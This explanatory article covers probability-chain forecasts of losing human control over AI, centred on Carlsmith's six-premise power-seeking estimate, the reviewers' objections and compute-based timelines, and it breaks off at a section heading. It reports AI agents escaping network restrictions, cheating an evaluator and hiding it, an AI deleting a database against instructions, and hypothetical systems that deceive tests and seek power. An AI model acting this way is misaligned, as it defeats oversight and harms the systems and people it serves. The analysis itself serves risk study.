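# Conditional probability models for forecasting loss of human control over advanced AI by a given date

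## What is being forecast, and what does a chain of conditional probabilities say?

Loss of control over AI is a possible future event in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Researchers and forecasters have tried to estimate its probability, often by a stated year such as 2035 or 2070. One common method splits the event into a chain of steps. The forecaster estimates the probability of the first step, then of each later step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities together. Each step and its probability form a link in the chain. The best-known example is the six-link estimate that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made in 2021.

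Multiplying the probabilities is simple, and most of the difficulty is in defining the events. Forecasters use "loss of control", "takeover", "catastrophe" and "doom" for outcomes whose death tolls can differ by billions, and readers can easily mistake a figure for one as a figure for another.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), instead required "no clear path to regaining control". The change affects borderline cases, such as one where people could stop a rogue system only by switching off most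 of the world's data centres for several months. This case counts as loss of control under the newer wording, but under the older wording a forecaster could argue either way, because a path to regaining control exists.

The report deals with active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine the people overseeing them. It sets aside passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct anything important. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI would also make humans lose control, even if no AI gained it. A chain of conditional probabilities that ends in an AI takeover leaves out both routes.

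Loss of control also comes in degrees. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 of those described the outcome concretely enough for the team to put a price on it. They judged each scenario on severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees:

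- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. Containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and as permanent as an event can be. Human extinction is the main example.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which is the threshold the US government set in 2011 for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The smallest damage among the 12 scenarios was $30 billion, so none of them counts as a deviation.

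One weakness of the scheme for forecasting is that its graph cannot show an event that is mild but permanent, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain. A world in which people live comfortably but have no say over their future therefore has no obvious place among the three degrees, although it would meet the Safety Report's definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts that definition, notes that control can be impossible to regain even if not everyone dies. The Safety Report's definition roughly covers the upper part of the bounded degree and all of the strict one, so a forecaster who considers only the strict degree should give a lower probability.

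Other scales use different thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few options for containment. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If it is right, there may be no single day on which control is lost, so forecasters who give a date need to specify which level counts as loss of control.

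### Four events that often stand in for it

Misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users, already happens. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, no human directed the individual steps. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio (2026) called that summer's incidents a "real-world preview" of loss of control.

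Whether the incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines the term as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident arguably met that definition for a while. It did not meet the Safety Report's definition, because people stopped the agents without extreme cost. The panel distinguishes the incident from severe loss of control, for which it gives neither a probability nor a date.

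Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model. If they are right, the incident is weaker evidence for the step in the chain where AI systems have bad goals, and stronger evidence for the step where companies deploy them carelessly.

Some definitions in force are so broad that they make the forecast trivial. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this could describe an AI system that cheats on a test, or the coding system that deleted a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds the example of a chatbot that bypasses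 one of its own guardrails. On that reading, loss of control has already happened, so its probability by 2035 is 100%.

In at least one set of published forecasts, a catastrophe means that AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Such a catastrophe can happen while AI stays under human control, for instance if terrorists use an obedient system to design a weapon. Loss of control can also happen with few or no deaths.

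Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses its say over its future for good, whether or not people survive. If people lose control of AI but regain it after a ruinous decade, that does not count. Extinction means everyone dies. Both are existential catastrophes, a term for human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

The same person can give each of these events a different probability without contradiction. The explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put AI takeover at 22%, and the death of most humans within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%. The 20% covers deaths from any cause, so dividing it by the 22% does not give the probability that a takeover kills most people. The explainer also reports that the median forecast among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually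 accurate forecasts in tournaments) was 2% for a catastrophe from AI and 0.4% for extinction.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used past events that resemble an AI takeover to estimate the risks from AI. He found that the expected degree of AI control over the world far exceeded the odds of extinction, and he placed existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, between the two. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, literal extinction follows about 25% of the time. Someone who accepted that guess and put the probability of takeover at 20% would put extinction through takeover at 5%, and either number could be reported as "the risk from AI".

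### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. If A and B are events, the probability of B given A is written P(B | A), and its definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A).

In words: take only the cases in which A happens, and ask in what share of them B happens too. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). With a third event the same step gives the chain rule:

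P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The rule holds for any events, whether or not they are independent, because each new factor is conditional on all the events before it.

The Safety Report lists three requirements for loss of control that could serve as links in the chain: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three, which is a good reason to estimate them separately.

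Here is an example with made-up numbers. A forecaster picks a milestone, meaning a defined level of AI capability, such as AI that can do all the work of a top AI researcher.

- The milestone arrives by 2035: 60%.
- Given the milestone, the systems that reach it are seriously misaligned: 30%.
- Given both, humans lose control by 2035: 40%.

The chain gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.072, or 7.2%. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, the milestone would arrive in 600. The systems would be seriously misaligned in 180 of those 600, and humans would lose control by 2035 in 72 of those 180.

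The 40% and the 7.2% reflect the same forecaster's beliefs. Quoting the 40% without its conditions overstates the forecast more than fivefold.

### The branches that the chain leaves out

The 7.2% figure is the probability that all three things happen. It isn't the total probability of losing control by 2035, because there are other ways to lose it. The Safety Report notes that someone could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems ought to be free of it. This wouldn't require the system to be misaligned. Stix and colleagues add "pure malfunctions", which involve no misaligned goal and might still occur if researchers solved alignment. The milestone may not be necessary either, because some writers reserve the term "loss of control" for AI that is smarter than humans, while others require only a machine that is capable enough.

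The law of total probability puts these routes back. The forecaster divides the future into branches that do not overlap and that together cover every possibility, then multiplies the probability of each branch by the probability of the event within it, and adds up the products. For branches B1, B2 and B3 and the event L:

P(L) = P(B1) × P(L | B1) + P(B2) × P(L | B2) + P(B3) × P(L | B3).

To continue the invented example, suppose the chance of losing control by 2035 is 5% if the milestone arrives without serious misalignment, and 1% if it does not arrive in time.

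| Branch | Probability of the branch | Chance of loss of control within it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone by 2035, serious misalignment | 18% | 40% | 7.2% |
| Milestone by 2035, no serious misalignment | 42% | 5% | 2.1% |
| No milestone by 2035 | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| All branches | 100% | | 9.7% |

The omitted branches raise the forecast by about a third. The size of the increase depends entirely on numbers that a chain leaves out, and even a 5% probability matters when it applies to 42% of futures.

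The table also shows why the two events in a conditional probability can't be swapped. Humans lose control in 97 of the 1,000 futures, and the milestone has arrived in 93 of those. So the probability of the milestone given loss of control is 96%, while the probability of loss of control given the milestone is 93 out of 600, or 15.5%.

In his published notes, Greenblatt uses a sum of the same form to estimate deaths rather than loss of control. He estimates that, given a takeover, everyone dies in about 25% of futures, and about 35% of people die in the other 75%. The weighted average is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%, which he rounds to half of humanity.

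### "By 2035", "ever", and under which policy

The probability that something happens by a date can only stay the same or rise as the date moves later. A chain for "ever" therefore needs different probabilities from a chain for "by 2035" in more than one link. In the invented example, the forecaster might give the milestone a 95% chance of arriving eventually. They might also raise the probability of loss of control from 40% to 60%, because a milestone that arrives in late 2034 leaves only about a year for things to go wrong by 2035, and removing the deadline removes that limit. With the misalignment link still at 30%, the product is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60, or 17.1%.

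It is easy to mix dated and undated probabilities by mistake. Using the dated milestone (60%) and the undated final link (60%) in the same chain gives 10.8%, the probability that the milestone is reached by 2035 and eventually leads, through misalignment, to loss of control. This is neither the probability of loss of control by 2035 nor the probability that it ever happens.

A forecaster also has to state what governments and companies are assumed to do. Suppose the 9.7% is the risk if current policy continues, and the forecaster sees a 30% chance of much stricter rules that would lower the risk to 3%. The unconditional forecast, which averages over both scenarios weighted by their probability, is 0.70 × 9.7% + 0.30 × 3%, or about 7.7%. That is the number to use for a bet, but a legislator who wants to know what happens if nobody acts would find the 9.7% more useful. Two forecasters who publish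 9.7% and 7.7% may therefore not disagree. The forecaster also has to date "current policy", since it could mean the laws in force today or include commitments that take effect next year.

### What every chain assumes

Four conditions have to hold before the product of the links is a forecast of loss of control by a given date.

- The events have definitions that would let two people agree afterwards on whether each one happened. The invented example fails here. "Serious misalignment" could mean the kind of cheating that OpenAI's agents did in 2026, in which case 30% is far too low, or it could mean a settled aim of taking power. The Safety Report concedes that even the thresholds at which AI systems would be likely enough to undermine control are hard to assess.
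- Each link is conditional on all the earlier links. The 40% describes a world that already has very capable and seriously misaligned AI, and forecasters can find it hard to keep such a world in mind. One who slips back to the world in general would put 9.7% in the last place instead of 40%, and the chain would come out at 1.7%.
- No path to the event is missing. Otherwise the product is a floor under the probability, even if every link is correct.
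- The date applies to every link, including those that do not mention it. The 30% for misalignment has to describe systems that arrive by 2035, after fewer years of safety research than systems that arrive in 2060 would have behind them. Estimates from elsewhere often run on another clock. Redwood Research's 25% counts extinction within 300 years of a takeover, so nobody can attach it to the end of this chain and call the result the probability of extinction by 2035.

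## How did Joseph Carlsmith get from advanced AI to a probability of catastrophe?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

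The estimate covers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems pursue objectives their designers did not intend, they try to gain and keep power because power helps with almost any objective, and people fail to stop them. Carlsmith concentrated on power-seeking because other faults are easier to contain. A nuclear meltdown does great harm, but the fallout does not work against the people cleaning it up. The 5% excludes catastrophes that people cause with obedient AI, so it is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

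### Which AI systems the argument covers

All six premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
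- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to work out, fairly accurately, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

The Go program AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness, because it models nothing except the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not planning in this sense unless it chooses its words to advance some objective. Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness is whether a system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

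Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold for what counts as an APS system. Such a system need not match humans at everything, and several programs working together can count as one. He warns that some systems above the threshold might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. The low threshold makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the later ones harder. A forecaster who pictures a superintelligence when estimating the later premises is giving probabilities for a different kind of system.

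### The six premises and their product

Every premise carries the 2070 deadline and is conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
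| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first five premises gives 5.4%, the closest figure in the chain to a probability of losing control. The fifth premise is stricter than the International AI Safety Report's definition because it requires nearly everyone to be permanently disempowered. A temporary loss of control could meet the fourth premise but not the fifth. A forecaster who accepts these numbers but uses the Safety Report's definition should therefore estimate a probability between 5.4% and 13.5% for this route, assuming that any loss of control under that definition would cost at least $1 trillion.

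Open Philanthropy also invited outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities to the premises, and published twelve of the reviews. Several of the most serious objections come from these reviews.

### Premise 1: feasibility (65%)

The first premise is that by 2070 "it will become possible and financially feasible" to build APS systems. Carlsmith spent little time on this premise and relied on other people's forecasts. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which starts from the computing power of the human brain and extends trends in machine learning, gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence was 2038. In a 2017 survey, experts were asked how likely it was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066.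 Their median answer was over 30% or over 50%, depending on how the question was put. For the full automation of labour by the same year, they gave 3% or 10%. Carlsmith thought the survey answers were too inconsistent to be given much weight.

None of these forecasts is about APS systems. AI might meet the APS definition well before it could replace every worker, or it might do most jobs without much strategic awareness. Carlsmith's 65% therefore includes an unstated judgement about how the milestones relate. He wrote that giving this premise less than about 10% seemed "weirdly confident" to him. The philosopher David Wallace, who reviewed the report, expected progress to take longer and gave the premise 10%.

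### Premise 2: incentives (80%)

The second premise is that "there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems." Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest material is flammable wood, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables. Similarly, developers might want only a capable system and find that the cheapest training method produces one that plans.

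He gives the high number mainly because systems that can plan are useful. Selling a product or running an experiment requires choosing actions by their likely results as conditions change, and a system that cannot do this is much less valuable. He also thinks that planning could appear as a by-product of training.

The main alternative is a collection of narrow tools. In Carlsmith's example of automating a chief executive's planning, one program could propose plans, a second predict their earnings, a third predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth split them into tasks. No single program would be pursuing the company's earnings, but Carlsmith answers that the combination would still plan with strategic awareness. People could do some of the steps and check the rest, but he expects competition to push them out as the machines get faster. He also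 concedes that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI will need for a task, which is a good reason to keep the probability well below 100%.

### Premise 3: the difficulty of alignment (40%)

The third premise is that it is much harder to build an APS system that never seeks power in unintended ways, in any situation it meets in use, than to build one that does but is "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway".

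It depends on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that an APS system that plans in pursuit of faulty objectives will by default have reasons to seek power too. Suppose a system runs the electricity grid for two towns, and a fault in its objectives makes it favour one of them during storms. This would harm the other town but wouldn't threaten humanity. The danger would come if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to take the grid back. Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false.

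An AI can learn the wrong objective in two ways. First, developers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, an AI in a boat race earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Second, an AI may learn the wrong objective even from a perfect reward. If every training maze has a green arrow at the exit, the AI may learn to look for green arrows, and it will follow them even when they are somewhere else.

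Engineers have solved hard safety problems before, but Carlsmith thinks AI differs in three ways. Nobody understands how large AI models work internally well enough to predict their behaviour. Unlike a bridge or an aeroplane, an AI system that aims to be deployed has a reason to behave well in tests. Trial and error is also a poor method when a single error could spread too far to contain.

Carlsmith's 40% is lower than these arguments might suggest, partly because the premise does not require good behaviour in every possible situation. He thought that standard very difficult to meet, but developers can fall short of it and still avoid trouble by limiting what a system can do or controlling the situations it faces.

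Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave the premise a 15% probability. He thought it plausible that developers would find it easy in practice to select for systems that do not seek power. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, since developers will train against any power-seeking they can see, whereas evolution did not select against it in humans. But he has doubts, because such a system would have to understand perfectly well how power could help it and still reject every plan that used power.

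Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide range of goals will seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such proofs. If he is right, instrumental convergence loses its formal support. Carlsmith's informal argument could still hold, but it would have to rest on evidence about how trained systems behave.

### Premise 4: damage after deployment (65%)

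The fourth premise is that some deployed APS systems will seek power in "unintended and high-impact ways". Carlsmith suggests a threshold of $1 trillion, in 2021 dollars, for the combined damage from all such systems.

Carlsmith does not expect companies to deploy systems that visibly misbehave, because customers would not buy them. He worries about systems that pass every test and are extremely useful. They might offer cures for diseases, large profits or a military advantage. Developers have an incentive to deploy such systems because they collect the benefits while the rest of the world bears most of the risk, and any developer that holds back may lose to one that does not.

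The number of developers also matters. In a hypothetical case where ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In practice the chances are not independent, because developers may share the same methods and mistakes.

One anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave this premise a probability of only 10%, expecting smaller failures to prompt corrections before the damage got that large. Carlsmith agrees that liability, regulation and lost sales keep other dangerous industries fairly safe. But he replies that these pressures work on faults people can detect, and a system that can tell a test from real use might show no faults until later.

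### Premise 5: permanent disempowerment (40%)

The fifth premise is that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. This doesn't require a single machine to rule the world. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them, even though no single human rules them.

An AI system that seeks power could fail to get it in many ways. It would need computing power, money, and either automated factories or people willing to work for it. It would have to stay hidden or defend itself, and its opponents would have AI of their own. Societies have also turned away from powerful technologies. Nuclear accidents helped shrink the US nuclear industry, and ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning.

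Carlsmith calls early failures in weaker systems "warning shots", and he gives three reasons why they might not be enough:

- Developers may fix the symptom. Penalising a system for lying could teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will catch.
- More capable systems are better at foreseeing which attempts would fail, so warning shots could become rarer while the underlying problem remains.
- Some developers may carry on regardless, as many governments and companies did after the first warnings about climate change.

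Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, put this premise at 20%. He thought power would be spread among many actors who could control computing resources and use AI to defend themselves. This would make correction relatively easy unless AI capabilities grew explosively or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the premise at 95%. He expected the world to respond badly and saw many ways it might never get a suitable warning.

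### Premise 6: catastrophe (95%)

The last premise is that "this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe", which is mostly a question of values. Much less would be lost if the AI systems in charge made a good future themselves. Aschenbrenner gave this premise 50% because he thought the systems' values would probably be only slightly off, and might even be better than human ones.

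Carlsmith doubts that intelligent systems converge on good values simply because those values are right. He accepts that sharing power with AI might one day be the right choice, but the premise concerns a transfer of power that nobody chose.

### Which premises matter most

The estimate multiplies the probabilities of the six premises, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The premises therefore differ in influence only by how far a reasonable person might change their probabilities. Ten of the twelve reviewers gave a probability for each of the first five premises, and nine of those ten also gave one for the sixth. The table shows the result of substituting the reviewers' lowest and highest probabilities for one premise at a time, with the other five unchanged.

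| Premise | Lowest number, and the result | Highest number, and the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 10%, giving 0.8% | 90%, giving 7.1% |
| 2. Incentives | 20%, giving 1.3% | 90%, giving 5.8% |
| 3. Alignment | 0.1%, giving 0.01% | 80%, giving 10.3% |
| 4. Damage | 10%, giving 0.8% | 95%, giving 7.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5%, giving 0.06% | 95%, giving 12.2% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 50%, giving 2.7% | 98%, giving 5.3% |

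Only the third and fifth premises can double the estimate by themselves, because at 40% they have the most room to rise. Raising both to 60% would bring the total to 11.6%. How far they can lower the estimate depends heavily on one reviewer, Thorstad, who gave very low probabilities for both. Without his numbers, the lowest totals from changing these two premises are 1.9% and 2.6%, and the biggest reductions come from doubts about feasibility and about the trillion dollars of damage.

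### The reviewers' totals and the later revision

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77%. Half of the reviewers gave 2% or less, and five gave more than 5%. With a spread this wide, the choice of average makes a great difference. The median of the twelve estimates is below 3%, while the mean is about 17%.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would exist by 2070, but his numbers imply about a 17% chance of disempowerment if they do. The engineer was 90% sure that they would exist and put the risk from them at only 2.5%. If APS systems arrive early, Wallace's estimate should therefore rise much more than the engineer's.

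In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no reason for the change and no new probabilities for the premises. In written replies to one reviewer, he said he was thinking of revising the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed. That change alone would probably not explain the new estimate, since the fifth premise's probability would have to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring the total to 10%.

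### Soares's objections and Carlsmith's replies

That reviewer was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. His review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, includes the highest estimate of the twelve. Soares used a version of the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible, aligned ones are much harder to build, and the misaligned ones that people deploy cause an existential catastrophe. He gave these premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick guesses for the six-premise version came to 69%. He thought both figures were too low, partly because he believes that long chains of premises understate risk.

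On feasibility, Soares argued that experts could no longer name specific technical barriers. Fifteen years earlier they had pointed to image recognition and Go, and AI had since mastered both. Carlsmith was sympathetic but compared AI with brain emulation, where fifty years of good neuroscience may still have made less than half the progress needed.

Carlsmith's disagreement with Soares about alignment is largely about how people behave under pressure. Soares thought alignment could fail even if the technical problem was not exceptionally hard, as long as solving it took longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment. He expected developers to train away the visible signs of bad intentions and carry on. Carlsmith expected years of work with systems advanced enough to provide real evidence about the problem, and slow adoption by armies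 and businesses. He also thought that a system caught drawing up plans to kill everyone would cause much more alarm than Soares expected.

Soares then disputed the step from the fourth premise to the fifth. He thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet too weak to kill everyone, so the world might pass through that range too quickly to get a warning. He also did not expect the world to use a warning well. He called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risk, and predicted that governments would still not stop dangerous research on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction to the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He could imagine research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped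 it. Soares agreed that such an event might change minds, but thought it unlikely that an AI would fall in that range.

Carlsmith explains the gap by saying that he gives real weight to the optimistic answer on many questions where Soares is more than 90% sure of the pessimistic one. Small differences on each premise compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Six premises at 90% each give a total of 53%, while six at 70% give 12%.

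### The argument as an interactive model

In 2023 a team of risk modellers rebuilt the argument in Analytica, a program that represents a model as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence others. Users can set the probabilities of the six premises with sliders, or choose any reviewer's probabilities, and see the result change. The core calculation still multiplies the six probabilities together, but the team added two things to the model.

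The first addition replaces each single probability with a distribution of the reviewers' estimates. The model converts a probability p into its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 2.9 for 95% and about −2.9 for 5%. It assumes that the reviewers' log-odds follow a bell curve, then converts the curve back to probabilities, which keeps every value between 0% and 100%. When the model carries these distributions through the multiplication, about half of the resulting estimates fall below 1% and about a tenth exceed 15%. This range describes how much people like the reviewers disagree, but it is not a margin of error for the risk itself, because the dozen reviewers were invited and are not a random sample.

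The second addition brings in evidence from outside the six steps, such as comparisons with earlier technologies or with humanity's effect on other species. Users decide how much weight to give this evidence relative to the six-step chain. Participants in a workshop on the model wanted to weight the two equally, which would give the outside evidence more weight than the default setting did.

The workshop participants also found problems in the premises themselves. They suggested splitting the third premise into how likely developers are to build misaligned APS systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. Even if alignment is hard, a careful company could manage it while a careless rival does not. The fourth premise would then have to cover both worlds where aligned systems help with defence and worlds where every system is misaligned. A single probability for all of these is an average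 over several scenarios, which few people can work out in their heads.

They wanted to replace "advanced capability" with measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. The order in which these skills arrive could change the risk. An AI that understands its situation but plans badly might make clumsy attempts at manipulation, which would serve as warnings. One with great technical skill and little understanding might still help release a biological weapon in a single step.

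Critics also objected to the trillion-dollar damage threshold. An AI system could gain power legally, because people keep handing it more responsibility, or through a quiet coup that relied on persuasion and economic pressure, without first causing a trillion dollars of damage. Such a takeover would fail the fourth premise and be excluded from the final probability, which is a serious gap in a forecast of loss of control. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count towards the total.

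### What 2025 and 2026 change

In 2021 Carlsmith wrote that AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and some systems outperform leading experts at work that brings real power. Whether any of them meets the APS definition depends on how strictly one reads "strategic awareness", but the estimate of 65% by 2070 now looks too low. The second premise has gained even more support. Carlsmith wrote that he would take substantial comfort if useful work turned out not to need planning systems, but developers have since invested heavily in building such systems.

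Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others alone gives 10.4% for disempowerment and 9.9% for existential catastrophe. Someone who accepted every other number from 2021, including those about alignment, would therefore have to double the estimate. The other numbers should probably change too. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s instead of the 2050s, researchers have less time to learn how to make them safe, and there are more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong.

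The evidence on misaligned behaviour is harder to interpret. In the security incidents of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during training and testing, but the known damage was far below the fourth premise's $1 trillion. Misbehaviour before release counts towards that premise only if a system escapes and gains influence in the world, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. On his account, early failures should raise the probability of the third premise, because they show that current training methods do not reliably produce the intended objectives. They could also lower the probability of the fifth, if companies and governments respond by correcting the problem while the systems are still weak enough to stop.

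## How do hardware and algorithm trends supply the date?

Carlsmith based his 65% probability that advanced AI would be feasible by 2070 largely on other people's forecasts. Many such forecasts extend two trends. Developers train AI systems with more computing power each year, and better algorithms get more out of the same amount. Forecasters use these trends to estimate the probability that a milestone will arrive in each year. To forecast loss of control by a given date, they also have to estimate how soon after the milestone people might lose control.

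### Effective compute

The amount of computation that goes into training an AI system depends on how much the developer spends and how much computation a dollar buys. Researchers call this amount compute. Effective compute multiplies it by the gain from better algorithms:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

If this year's methods reach last year's performance with a fifth of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold, and a developer with the same chips and budget has five times as much effective compute.

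One source for current growth rates is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa published by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. He calls his parameters educated guesses, though the compute figure agrees with near-term estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

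Together the two rates make effective compute grow 2.6 × 5 = 13-fold a year. The factor of 2.6 already combines growth in spending and chip performance. For instance, if a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computation each year, spending would have to double annually to produce 2.6-fold growth.

At 13-fold a year, effective compute grows 1,000-fold in about 2.7 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 13). If physical compute grew only 1.25-fold a year while algorithms kept their pace, the same increase would take 3.8 years. It would probably take longer, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a hardware slowdown would eventually slow algorithmic progress too.

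On these numbers, algorithms contribute more than hardware, but their contribution is harder to measure. METR lists measuring algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties about dates. For hardware, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* links to Epoch AI data in which the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. This figure covers all AI chips, so it can differ from growth in the compute used for the leading systems.

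### Cotra's and Davidson's models

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster must also know how much effective compute the milestone requires. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, one of the forecasts that Carlsmith used, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when developers could afford that much, allowing for better algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

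Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had compared computers with brains decades earlier. Cotra went further by converting expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of compute, and by turning uncertainty about how much compute is required into a spread of dates.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried in 2021 to do without a requirement. He treated AI research since 1956 as a series of trials, each of which could have produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost anything a human can. Each failure lowers the chance that the next trial succeeds. If each trial lasts a year and the first had a 1 in 300 chance, then after n failures the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (300 + n). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 was 16 ÷ 379,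 or about 4%.

Davidson then counted trials by research inputs, such as researchers and compute, instead of by years. Those inputs were growing quickly, so the coming years contained more trials than the same number of past years. This raised his central estimate to about an 8% chance by 2036. The method gives a starting point to someone who knows little about AI except how long and how hard people have tried to build it.

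Davidson's 2023 takeoff model returned to a compute requirement and added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do some research tasks speeds up the research that leads to AI that can do all of them. He split hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do 100%. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, which would take about 3.6 years to cross at today's 13-fold annual growth.

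With Davidson's own settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated data. A forecaster who accepted the model's structure in 2023 would therefore have had to move the date about a decade earlier because of these two growth rates.

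### METR's time horizons

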